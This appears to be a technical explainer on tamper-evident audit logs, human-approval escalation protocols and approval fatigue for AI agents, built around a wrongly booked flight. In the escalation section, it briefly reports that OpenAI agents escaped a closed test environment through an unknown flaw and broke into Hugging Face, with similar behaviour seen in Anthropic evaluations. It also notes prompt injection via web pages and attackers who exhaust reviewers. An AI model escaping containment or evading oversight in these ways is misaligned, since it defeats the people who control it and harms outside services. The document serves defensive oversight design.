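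An agent's runtime is the software that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model asks for. The runtime can write the audit record, and so can four other parties:

| Recorder | What it can record | What it can hide or miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | What it intended and what it believes it did | Any action, if the agent is faulty or an attacker has tricked it |
| The agent's runtime | Every tool call it carries out, whether or not the agent mentions it | Actions by another route, such as a saved login; the deployer can also edit its records |
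| A gateway | Requests it forwarded or refused | Traffic that bypasses it, and what the service did next |
| The service | The request it received and the effect | The principal's wishes and the earlier hops; it may also have a stake in the dispute |
| An independent recorder | Copies of the other parties' records, beyond their control | Anything they do not send |

The service that receives an agent's request is the best source for the effect of the agent's action. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The service may still be unable to tell who was behind the request, as Hugging Face found in July.

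A gateway is easier to add, because a deployer can install one without changing its agents. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, a vendor announcement from 2026, Traefik's gateway records refusals as well as approvals and keeps the full audit record rather than a sample. The company concedes that a full investigation also needs the application's own records of the business outcome. At the agency, a gateway would record the order for an economy seat but not the business-class ticket that resulted. The gateway also has to cover the call a tool makes to the system behind it, which the company says is often overlooked.

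Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer an auditing service that is independent of the agent, the user and the tools. They also describe a cheaper arrangement in which each company runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the company it is dealing with, over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the companies, but the airline would hold a copy of the agency's record from the day of the booking.

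For a small deployer, a profile could start with the simpler requirement that the agent be unable to change or delete its audit records.

### What a second record adds

The agency can edit its own record of an order but not the airline's, so if it later changes its record, the two will differ. In a refund dispute, the agency and the airline each want the other to pay, so anything their records agree on is probably true.

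This works only if the records are independent. Two logs under the same administrator's control are little better than one. If one company copies its entry from the other, it also copies any mistake. The airline should therefore record the fare code its own system received instead of the agency's summary.

### Signatures and hash chains

The first protection is the recorder's signature on each record. If anyone else changes the record, the signature no longer matches. But the recorder can still rewrite a record and sign the new version, and checking the signatures on the remaining records won't show that one was deleted.

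Signatures also become harder to trust over time. A credential may expire within an hour, but the record has to last for months. The recorder must keep its old public keys available, and an investigator needs evidence that the signature was made before the signing key expired or was stolen.

A hash chain makes changes to earlier records visible. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it. The agency's log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

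```text
Entry 1  10:02  limits received: economy, refundable, up to 400 euros
         previous: none    hash: a41f

Entry 2  10:04  limits passed on: economy, up to 380 euros
         previous: a41f    hash: 7c02

Entry 3  10:05  ticket ordered: economy
         previous: 7c02    hash: e95b

hash = SHA-256(text of the entry + previous hash)
```

Suppose the agency removes "refundable" from entry 1 to hide that it received the limit. The hash of entry 1 changes to, say, `1d88`, but entry 2 still contains `a41f`, so the chain breaks. The agency can repair it by putting the new hash into entry 2, which changes that entry's hash, and then updating entry 3 in the same way. A program can do this for a long log very quickly.

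The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside the agency has a copy of a recent hash. If the assistant app's company received `e95b` on the day of the booking, it can show that the rewritten chain ends in a different value. It can also use its copy to detect a shortened log. Without an outside copy, the agency could delete entry 3, and the first two entries would still match.

### Merkle trees

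A hash chain is slow to check. To show that entry 1 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the agency has to supply data for all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, it looks like this:

```text
                         root
              H1-4                  H5-8
         H1-2      H3-4        H5-6      H7-8
        H1  H2    H3  H4      H5  H6    H7  H8
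```

H1 is the hash of record 1, H1-2 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to the root, which depends on every record. To prove that record 8 is in the log, the agency gives the investigator an inclusion proof, which is made up of the hashes H7, H5-6 and H1-4, along with the record itself. The investigator hashes the record to get H8, hashes that with H7 to get H7-8, and uses the other two hashes in the same way to reach the root. If the result equals the root that the log's operator signed, the record is in the log.

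Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the longest proof. For a log of one million records:

```text
⌈log₂(1,000,000)⌉ = 20 hashes
20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. For example, an auditor saves the root, H1-4, when the log has four records. When the log has eight records, the agency supplies H5-8, and the auditor combines it with H1-4 and compares the result with the log's new root. If someone has changed any of the first four records, the two do not match.

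*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for both kinds of proof. One of its examples uses six hashes to link a log of 20 entries to a later version with 104 entries. The paper recommends that software check both the proof and the signature before returning a single yes or no. Otherwise, a program might accept a failed proof because its signature is valid.

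### Outside witnesses

A log's operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to the traveller and the other to a regulator. Each version would have a valid signature and valid proofs. This is called equivocation.

A witness is an outside party that keeps the latest signed root, often called a checkpoint, and accepts a new one only with proof that it extends the old one. In Traefik's design, the witness receives the checkpoints and proofs but not the requests or log contents, so a competitor or a consumer group could be the witness without reading private data. Help Net Security reports that a company using Traefik's system can also put the witness under its own risk team. That might satisfy the company's management, but a traveller would have more reason to trust a witness that the company does not employ.

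A witness protects only the records covered by the last checkpoint it received. If the agency sends a checkpoint every hour, it can still remove up to an hour of records unnoticed. A profile should therefore set a maximum interval between checkpoints.

### Receipts: did this record exist as claimed?

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF design for having an outside log confirm that a signed statement exists. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare the process to notarisation. For the wrong ticket, it would work like this:

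1. The airline signs its action record, or a hash of it.
2. It submits the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its published rules on which statements it accepts.
4. It adds the statement to a log that nobody can edit or reorder without detection.
5. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

The airline stores the receipt with the record. An investigator who has the service's public key can check the receipt months later without contacting the service. The service also has to log its acceptance rules, so an auditor can check a registration against the rules that applied at the time.

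The receipt proves that the airline signed this exact record and that it was in the log when the service issued the receipt. The record's contents can still be false. The log may also list statements in a different order than companies signed them, so investigators still need the timestamps and parent identifiers.

If someone steals the service's signing key, the standard lets the service roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. If a deployment has to withstand the compromise of one service, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several services and checking that they agree.

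### Attestation: is this record authentic?

A receipt does not show what software produced the record. The agency could have altered its recorder to leave out refund conditions, and the service would still log the result. Remote attestation can detect such alterations. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes three roles: an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that assesses the evidence, and a relying party that uses the verdict.

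A machine can build up the evidence in layers as it starts, with each layer hashing the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that loads the operating system. That program hashes the core of the operating system, which can in turn hash the recorder. The machine signs the hashes, and the verifier compares them with reference values, for instance from the recorder's maker. If the agency has modified the recorder, its hash will differ from the reference value.

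Attestation covers only the software that the machine measured. An unmodified recorder will store a false statement from the agent, and an agent running approved software can still follow a hidden instruction on a web page.

The agency needs both methods. With attestation alone, it could produce a genuine record with an approved recorder and delete it after the complaint, while a receipt alone would let it register a record from a doctored recorder. If the agency includes the attestation in the record before registering it, the receipt covers both the record and the attestation.

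The IETF status page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* showed in late November 2026 that the SCITT architecture had become a Proposed Standard in June. The receipt format by Steele and colleagues became one the same month, and the programming interface for transparency services was awaiting publication. The page also listed 39 related documents. More than a dozen of them mentioned agents in their titles, but none of these was an approved standard for agent records. The architecture document covers only software supply chains, for simplicity, but describes its method as suitable for other kinds of statement.

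The RATS architecture defines vocabulary and roles, but it is an informational document, not a standard. According to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, the formats for attestation results and reference values were still drafts in November 2026. A profile should therefore leave attestation optional for now, but it could make SCITT receipts binding under the ISO/IEC rules, at least for payments.

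### Events that nobody recorded

These methods protect existing records, but they do not prove that a company recorded every event, that a hostile service told the truth, or that several companies did not agree on a false story. Under SCITT, a company can also choose which of its records to register. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. If relying parties follow this advice, a company cannot use an unregistered record in its defence, but it can still choose not to register a record that shows its own mistake.

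Sequence numbers help reveal some omissions. If the agency numbers its requests to the airline and the airline receives 41 and 43, request 42 is missing. The numbers have to be part of the signed request, because a log whose recorder numbers only the events it keeps will never show a gap. Separate counters for each pair of companies prevent the airline from learning how many requests the agency sends to its rivals.

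An investigator can find more omissions by comparing both sides' records:

| Agency's record | Airline's record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Matches | The request probably happened as recorded |
| Present | Differs | A fault in transit, a recording error or a later change |
| Present | Missing | The request never arrived, or the airline did not record it |
| Missing | Present | The agency lost or hid its record, or someone else used its credentials |
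| Missing | Missing | Nothing happened, or both failed to record it |

The third case is ambiguous, but a signed acknowledgement can settle it. When the airline receives a request, it returns a signature over the request's hash. If the agency can produce this signature, the airline can't claim that the request never arrived.

The last case needs evidence from someone else. A charge on the traveller's bank statement shows that a purchase took place even if both companies deny it. Detecting collusion also requires outside evidence. The agency and the airline can write matching false records, but those records would also have to agree with the bank's record and the confirmation in the traveller's inbox.

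Some gaps have harmless causes, such as a power cut. A recorder should log them when it restarts, including the start, the end and, if known, the number of events lost. It can also write an empty entry every minute so that missing entries reveal an interruption. An unexplained gap around the time of a disputed purchase would then deserve a closer look. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply a similar idea to attestation by allowing the record to show that evidence is unavailable.

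### Private content in a permanent log

A log that outsiders can check should contain as little private information as possible. SCITT allows a company to register only the hash of a record and store the record itself elsewhere. The company should add a long random value to the record before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

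Even a log of hashes reveals some information. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that a registration shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. Steele and colleagues add that a receipt can reveal the length of the log. In their example, a log contains only notices of data breaches, so the receipt for one notice shows how many came before it. The agency should therefore not keep a separate log for refund complaints.

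If an auditor will need to read the content, the company can encrypt each record with a fresh key, then encrypt that key with the auditor's public key. If the auditor loses the private key, the content is lost, so the company may want to encrypt a second copy of each record's key for itself or a backup auditor.

Redaction means hiding part of a record before someone else sees it. If the whole record has a single hash, removing the passenger's name changes that hash, and the reader can no longer check the rest. The recorder can avoid this by hashing each field separately, with its own random value, and hashing the list of results. To hide the name, the company supplies only that field's hash. The reader can still check the fare and the refund condition, and can see that the company withheld a field.

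Erasing data is harder because data protection law can entitle people to have their personal data deleted, while an append-only log is designed to prevent deletion. If the log holds only hashes, the company can delete the record and its random value and leave the hash in place. The proofs for other records still work, and nobody can practically recover the content from the hash. Destroying the only key to an encrypted record has a similar effect. The remaining hash may still legally count as personal data.

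The company also has to delete backups and ask the other companies in the chain to delete their copies. It should then log the deletion and the reason for it, or an investigator may mistake the deletion for a cover-up. A profile should suspend ordinary deletion schedules for records in an open dispute, as far as the law permits.

Auditors also need a way to get the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an optional interface, not yet adopted, for searching by session, workflow, principal, agent, tool or time range, with controls on who may search. A smaller requirement would be enough for the wrong ticket. A company would have to return the matching records within a set time to anyone who provides a trace identifier and proves a right to see them. The traveller could then see the records of this booking, and an auditor could see those of the case under investigation. A search by principal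 needs stricter approval, because it could reveal every trip a person has taken. The company should log each search.

### How much storage this takes

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 500 consequential actions a day, and each record takes up 2 kilobytes:

```text
1,000 agents × 500 actions × 2 kB = 1,000,000 kB, or 1 GB a day
1 GB × 183 days = 183 GB in six months
```

This would fit on an ordinary laptop, but it excludes prompts and outputs, which can easily take up more space than the records. If they averaged 50 kilobytes per action, the company would need another 25 gigabytes a day, or about 4.6 terabytes in six months. The company can delete this text sooner than the records unless a law or an open dispute requires otherwise.

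Receipts add to the total. After six months, the log would hold 91.5 million records, and an inclusion proof could need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, which is more than 40% of the size of the record it protects. The company could instead combine each minute's records, about 347 on average, into a small Merkle tree and register only its root. It would then need 1,440 receipts a day instead of 500,000. However, the company could change or drop a record unnoticed until it registers that minute's root, so large payments may justify their own receipts.

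## How an agent hands a decision to a human operator

To prevent a wrong purchase rather than trace it afterwards, the agent has to ask someone first. An escalation transfers a decision from an agent to a human operator before the agent continues. Suppose the agency's agent finds at 10:05 that only a non-refundable economy fare is left. The traveller required a refundable fare, so the agent may not buy this one, but the traveller might prefer it to no ticket.

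An escalation has eight steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A trigger fires | The planned action and the rules for it | A decision to ask | No rule covers the action |
| 2. The action waits | The planned action | A paused task | The agent finds another route, such as a saved login |
| 3. The agent's software builds a request | The action, its effect and the reason for asking | A question that a person can judge | The question leaves out the refund condition |
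| 4. The request reaches a person | The request and a name or role | A delivered question | The notification gets lost, or the person is asleep |
| 5. The person proves who they are | A login or a key | A verified approver | The agent or a thief answers instead |
| 6. Software ties the answer to the action | The answer and the exact parameters | A signed approval or refusal | The agent uses the approval for a different purchase |
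| 7. The agent resumes or stops | The answer, or an expired deadline | A ticket or a closed task | The fare has changed in the meantime |
| 8. The companies record the outcome | The request, the answer and the result | Audit records | The record shows an approval but not what the person approved |

### What makes an agent stop and ask

The most reliable triggers are those that ordinary software can check, because they work even when the model has misunderstood its task or someone has tricked it.

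The simplest method is a fixed list of actions that always need approval. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds open infrastructure for agents, describes a system in which an administrator marks a tool as "Needs Approval". Any call to that tool stops, and a person receives a notification on a registered device showing the caller, the recipient of the call and the requested tool. A service can also keep its own list. In Model Context Protocol's July announcement, the database company Supabase says its tools could confirm actions with the user, such as creating a new project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

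A list works only where the request specifies the action. An MCP call includes the tool's name, but an A2A message has no field for the operation, so the agency's software has to infer from the text what the traveller's agent is requesting. AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller declares its intended operation, but nobody has registered such an extension yet. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may do, since otherwise an agent could declare authority it doesn't have.

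A threshold adds a value to the list, such as requiring approval for any purchase above 400 euros. Software can easily check a price, but an agent could stay under the threshold by making two bookings of 300 euros each, so the rule needs a running total for the whole task. Reversibility and data sensitivity are harder to check because someone has to label them in advance. The reservation system can return a field that marks a fare as non-refundable, but medical details in free text carry no such label.

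Detecting missing authority doesn't require a list, because a service or gateway can detect that a token doesn't cover the request. For example, a gateway from the software company MuleSoft can require a second access token and, if the token is missing, put the task into A2A's "auth required" state without any decision by the model.

Software can detect some conflicts between instructions, such as a set of limits that no available fare meets. But if the traveller sets a ceiling of 400 euros and then writes "get me there tonight whatever it costs", a model has to detect the contradiction. Detecting the agent's own uncertainty depends entirely on the model, since no gateway can detect that an agent is unsure which of two passengers named Schmidt is supposed to fly.

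The incidents of 2026 are a reason not to rely solely on an agent's judgement about when to ask a human. OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a security benchmark inside a closed test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. According to AGNTCY, they got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and controlled evaluations at Anthropic showed the same pattern. These cases show that an agent won't necessarily stop when it lacks permission, but they were security tests, so they don't show how often an agent booking flights would ask when it should. Kühlewind and Birkholz call failure to escalate the "rarer case", but they give no figures.

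A deployer can measure this for its own agents. It could run 200 test bookings, 40 of which need approval, and count how many of the 40 the agent failed to send for approval and how often the agent asked for approval unnecessarily. Unnecessary requests matter too because, NIST warns, people who get too many requests start to approve them automatically.

A profile should require an escalation trigger only where software can enforce it, and treat the agent's own questions as a useful extra. If an agent fails to ask, the log will contain no request, but an auditor can find the omission by searching for actions that exceeded a threshold and whose approval field is "none".

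### Asking through MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can request input from the user through a feature called elicitation. The server returns an "input_required" result containing the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a form mode, in which the client shows the user a form with a few simple fields, and a URL mode, in which the client sends the user to a web page.

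Servers must not use a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Form answers pass through the client, where they could end up in a log or in the text the model reads. NIST points out that an agent could use a password collected this way to impersonate the user. The server must request such data through a web page instead, and the client must show the page's host and get the user's consent before opening it. The Agent Client Protocol's own feature for letting agents question users is based on these rules.

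Form mode has a similar weakness when it is used for approvals. The answer comes from the client, so the server can't verify that a person, rather than the agent's software, filled in the form. On a web page, the server can check the person's login itself. Form mode is therefore fine for a seat preference, but a purchase needs a web page or a signed approval.

Three details could mislead an auditor:

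- The user can accept, decline or cancel. "Cancel" covers a person who closed the window, but also a browser that failed to load the page, so a service should treat it as a missing answer and not as a refusal.
- In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The user may have refused the payment once there. The July version also removed the notice that the interaction was complete, according to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026), so the client finds out by repeating its call.
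- A form field can have a default, which is the value the user sees before typing anything. If a server sets the default for "Buy this ticket?" to true, the user may get a box that is already ticked. A profile should forbid this for approvals.

### A2A's two waiting states

A2A has one waiting state for information and another for permission. The specification illustrates the first, "input required", with a flight booking. The user writes "Book me a flight", the agent asks where the flight should leave from and go to, and the client replies with a new message under the same task identifier. The reply has the role "user", but in A2A this means only that the message came from the calling side, so the traveller's agent could have written it without asking anyone.

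"Auth required" is less clearly defined. The specification's list of states describes it as a need for authentication, which would mean logging in, but a later section uses it for any action that needs further authorisation. AGNTCY notes that A2A deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. However, A2A does not allow an agent to assume that permission obtained in this state also covers later messages in the same task, unless the agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension provides for it.

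A profile could separate the two states according to whether the answer would widen the agent's authority. An aisle seat is a preference, so "input required" is enough. Giving up the refund removes one of the traveller's limits, so that decision should use "auth required" and need a signed approval.

### Reaching a person through the login system

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an agent reach a person who is not looking at its screen. The agent's software identifies the user to an authorisation server, which sends a prompt to that person's phone. The software gets a token if the person approves, or an error if the person refuses or the request expires. The request can include a short message for the person and structured permissions like the flight limits. However, the server must already be able to identify the user, so the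 airline couldn't use CIBA to reach a traveller it knows only by a reference number.

Step-up authentication, defined in the IETF standard RFC 9470, solves the narrower problem of getting a stronger or more recent login. If the traveller logged in yesterday with a password, a service can refuse the request and require a stronger login method or a login from the last five minutes. The software then sends the traveller to log in again and retries with the new token. The new login is good evidence that the right person was present, but it does not show what they agreed to.

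The four mechanisms cover different parts of an escalation:

| Field | MCP elicitation | A2A waiting states | CIBA | Step-up authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the person | Required | Optional | Optional, short | None |
| Exact action | None | None | Optional, as structured permissions | None |
| Possible answers | Accept, decline, cancel | Free-form | Approve or refuse | A new login |
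| Deadline for the answer | None | None | Yes | None |
| Outcome if nobody answers | Not defined | Not defined | No token | No access |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None | None |
| Role of the person to reach | None | None | None; names a user | None |

None of them has a standard field for reversibility or for the role of the person to reach. Only CIBA sets a deadline, and none lets the sender state what should happen if it passes. NIST acknowledges that standards for human approval of agents' actions may not exist yet. A profile would have to define these fields and could carry them in A2A's extensible metadata.

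### The request for the last seat

With the missing fields added, the agency's agent could send this request:

```json
{
  "escalation_id": "e41c09b7",
  "trace_id": "8a3c60f7d169f8d21e9c4b7f05a2d613",
  "requested_by": "booking-agent.agency.example",
  "approver": {"role": "principal", "id": "traveller-52c8"},
  "action": {
    "operation": "issue_ticket",
    "target": "tickets.airline.example",
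    "flight": "EX482",
    "date": "2026-12-14",
    "cabin": "economy",
    "refundable": false,
    "max_price_eur": 372
  },
  "action_hash": "SHA-256 of the action field",
  "effect": "You pay up to 392 euros, including a 20-euro fee.
             You get no money back if you cancel.",
  "reversible": false,
  "reason": "No refundable economy seat is left under 400 euros.",
  "options": ["approve", "refuse"],
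  "deadline": "2026-12-01T10:35:00Z",
  "default": "refuse"
}
```

The line break in "effect" is only for readability. Ordinary code should produce the text in "effect" from the "action" field and the agency's fee, because a model might write "Great fare found!" and leave out the refund condition, which is the one thing the traveller has to decide about.

"Approver" names a role as well as a person because the right person can change. For a traveller, the role and the person are the same, but a company's request might go to the "duty manager", and the company would look up who is on duty.

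The traveller's original permission ends at 10:15, so every token in the chain expires before the deadline. An approval at 10:30 can't renew that permission. The assistant app company's authorisation server has to issue a new one that allows this non-refundable fare, and each company then passes it on under the narrowing rule.

If nobody answers by 10:35, the request counts as refused. If silence meant approval, an attacker could get a request approved by blocking the notification. The airline also has to reject an approval that arrives after 10:35, even if the signature is valid.

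Treating silence as a refusal can cause harm. Suppose the agent is moving the traveller to another flight and has already cancelled the old one when it asks about the new price. If the traveller doesn't answer, they have no flight. The agent should ask before the first step it cannot undo, and the request should cover the whole sequence.

### Tying the approval to one purchase

An approval that amounts to "yes" for a certain task is dangerous. The agency's agent could use it to buy a business-class seat or a flight on another day, and the approval would look equally valid. A hash of the exact parameters prevents this:

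1. The assistant app shows the traveller the action and computes the hash from the data it displays. It does not copy the hash from the request.
2. The traveller approves. The app company's authorisation server signs the answer together with the hash, the escalation identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agency's agent orders the ticket and attaches the approval.
4. The airline puts the order it received into the agreed format and computes the hash again.
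5. If the two hashes match and nobody has used the identifier before, the airline issues the ticket.

If the agent has changed "economy" to "business", the hashes differ and the airline refuses the order. The identifier is necessary because a second, identical order would have the same hash. It also prevents a duplicate purchase when a connection breaks and the agent has to resend its MCP call, because the airline recognises the identifier and returns the existing ticket.

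An exact hash can be too strict. If it covered a price of 372 euros and the fare fell to 371, the approval would no longer match. The example therefore includes a maximum price in the hashed data, and the airline checks the actual price against that maximum.

AGNTCY has sketched a signed permission but does not issue it today. The permission lists the user, the agents, the task, one action and the one service that the agent may restart. It has no hash of the parameters. Without the hash, the permission is probably sufficient for a restart, which has few parameters, but not for a ticket.

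Microsoft's draft specification for audit logs has optional fields for a hash of the action's arguments and for the approver's identity. In version 1.0, the hash that protects each log entry does not cover these fields, so someone could replace the approver's name and the entry would still pass the check. Microsoft plans to cover both fields in version 1.1. A profile should require them in the signed part of the record from the start.

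The record should also include the escalation identifier, so that an auditor can find what the traveller saw. The companies should record refused and expired requests, just as they should record refused actions. Otherwise, if an agent kept asking until someone said yes, the record would show only the approval.

### Whose human gets the question

In a chain of agents, the one that needs permission often can't contact the person who can give it. A2A solves this by letting each agent pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. When the agency's agent marks its task "auth required", the traveller's agent can do the same with the task it is carrying out for the traveller.

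AGNTCY illustrates this with an engineer who asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout is slow and fix it if safe. The agent calls a specialist agent, which proposes restarting the payment service. Both tasks pause, and the engineer sees this proposal next to the original assignment. AGNTCY holds that the approver needs both to judge the request. This flow is still a design, because the link between the "Needs Approval" rule and the A2A state doesn't exist yet.

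A profile could require an agent to send a question to whoever set the limit involved, since the nearest person may not have the authority to decide. For example, an employee at the agency could answer within a minute, but has no right to give up the traveller's refund. The traveller decides about refunds and the 400-euro ceiling. If the agency requires staff to check every ticket over 1,000 euros, an employee decides about those tickets. If a request breaks limits set by two parties, both have to approve it.

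Companies in the middle can change the question or answer it themselves. The signed approval protects against this because the agency's agent cannot forge the signature of the app company's server. The agent can still delay the question or fail to pass it on, and the default refusal then applies.

Each hop also takes time. If the airline holds the seat until 10:40, the agency might need an answer by 10:38 and the app might give the traveller until 10:35. A client that loses its connection may miss status messages under A2A, and an agent may stop sending notifications after several failed attempts, so the traveller's agent should also check the task's status regularly.

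The state names also change between protocols. A question from the reservation system starts as "input_required" in MCP and may have to become "auth required" in A2A. A profile should specify how one maps to the other and require every company to keep the same escalation identifier.

### Pausing or stopping a running task

A person may also want to interrupt an agent that hasn't requested any input. A2A has an operation to cancel a task but none to pause it. A cancelled task cannot resume, and cancellation may fail, for example because the task has already finished. The traveller's agent can send "please wait" to a running task, but the agency's agent doesn't have to accept further messages. Even if it accepts this one, work pauses only if its model interprets the message correctly and follows it.

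The deployer can build a more reliable pause outside the model. The deployer's gateway stops forwarding consequential actions, but the agent may keep searching for fares. When the person lifts the pause, the gateway has to recheck the permission, the price and any approval, because any of them may have expired. To stop the agent permanently, the deployer can shut down its software and revoke its tokens.

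Stopping an agent should take less effort than approving its actions, because an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay. Stop requests still need some protection, or a competitor could halt an agency's bookings. AGNTCY points out that A2A already requires an agent to verify that the caller has access to a task before cancelling it. The traveller could then stop their own booking, but only the agency's staff could stop the agency's agent for all customers.

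A stop also has to reach every agent in the chain. When the app cancels its task at the agency, the agency's agent has to cancel its own task at the airline. If the airline issues the ticket before that second cancellation arrives, the stop is too late. A profile should therefore require the reply to a stop to list which actions finished, which never started and which have an unknown outcome, so that the traveller knows whether there is a ticket to dispute.

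## How many decisions people can review, and how well

An escalation can pass every technical check without anyone having considered the request. For example, an approval can have a valid signature and a hash that matches the purchase, even though the person who approved it had 40 other requests waiting and didn't read this one.

### The workload

A deployer can estimate how many human operators it needs to answer its agents' requests:

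```text
operators = escalations per hour × handling time in hours
            ÷ share of working time available for reviews
```

Suppose a travel company runs 200 agents. Each agent escalates three decisions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to review each decision. These figures are all invented.

```text
200 agents × 3 escalations = 600 escalations an hour
600 × 2/60 hours           = 20 operators at full load
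20 ÷ 0.7                   = 28.6, so 29 operators at 70%
```

Twenty people could keep up only if the requests arrived evenly and nobody took a break. When a storm cancels flights, hundreds of requests arrive at once, and many expire before anyone reads them.

Over an eight-hour day, the agents send 4,800 requests. If 0.5% of them are harmful, reviewers who catch 75% let six through:

```text
4,800 × 0.005 = 24 harmful requests
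24 × 0.75     = 18 caught
24 − 18       = 6 approved
```

Each of the 29 reviewers gets about 166 requests a day, of which fewer than one is harmful on average. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully people review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests, only half a percentage point less than someone who approved everything unread.

### How often people approve

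Most of the usage data comes from coding agents, which ask before they run a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects that they often approve out of habit, although it concedes that most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, or they may find more to disagree with in them.

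A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work. The same study notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase in automatic approval may reflect users changing the settings to suit their preferences. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses independent logs of real coding sessions, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. These figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moment.

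Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust.

Approval prompts can also be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in the script. Such reports can't show how often review worked, because people don't report problems that a reviewer prevented.

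### What reviewers miss

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the travel company's reviewers caught harmful requests at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, they would let about 21 of the 24 through.

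That comparison needs caution because the testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the result to justify making the classifier the default. An employee who checks refunds for a living might do better, though probably not after reviewing a hundred requests in a day.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

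Time spent distinguished tasks where participants resolved the defect from those where they did not better than confidence did. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer time includes repairs. If careful review also doubled the travel company's handling time to four minutes, the company would need 58 operators instead of 29.

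A warning may improve attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap in detection remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

More information does not necessarily help reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that people missed small but important errors in long displays of an agent's steps. A display focused on the steps gave useful context but could encourage people to rely on the agent too much.

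Automation bias is psychologists' term for this tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Researchers found it in people using automated systems long ago, but there is still little evidence on agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight of AI is conceptual or uses artificial tasks.

### Alert fatigue elsewhere

NIST compares agents' approval prompts with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. NIST calls the habit of automatic approval "consent fatigue" and warns that such approvals no longer show that anyone accepted responsibility. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST repeated the warning about consent exhaustion at a 2026 conference, according to Biometric Update. The comparison is imperfect because most of an agent's prompts deserve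 approval, while every prompt in an MFA attack is illegitimate.

Security teams face a similar problem when attackers hide an intrusion among thousands of false alarms. An analyst can return to an alert later, but someone approving a purchase usually has one chance to stop it. Hospital doctors often dismiss warnings from prescribing software, but they may be right to do so because they know the patient. A high dismissal rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness any more than a 97% approval rate does.

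*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how fatigue affects a person reviewing an agent's actions. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With 125 proposed actions, escalating 72% of them let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating all of them let 39% through because the reviewer was exhausted. An attacker could exploit this by tiring the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. The simulation uses no data from people, and its main result follows from the fatigue it assumes, but it shows why a profile shouldn't treat more escalations as safer.

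### Approving each action or supervising the whole

Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, argues in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* that agents move too fast for a person to govern them step by step. She wants monitoring, traceable actions and limits on the damage an agent can do. NIST points to a related remedy, "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned set of actions once.

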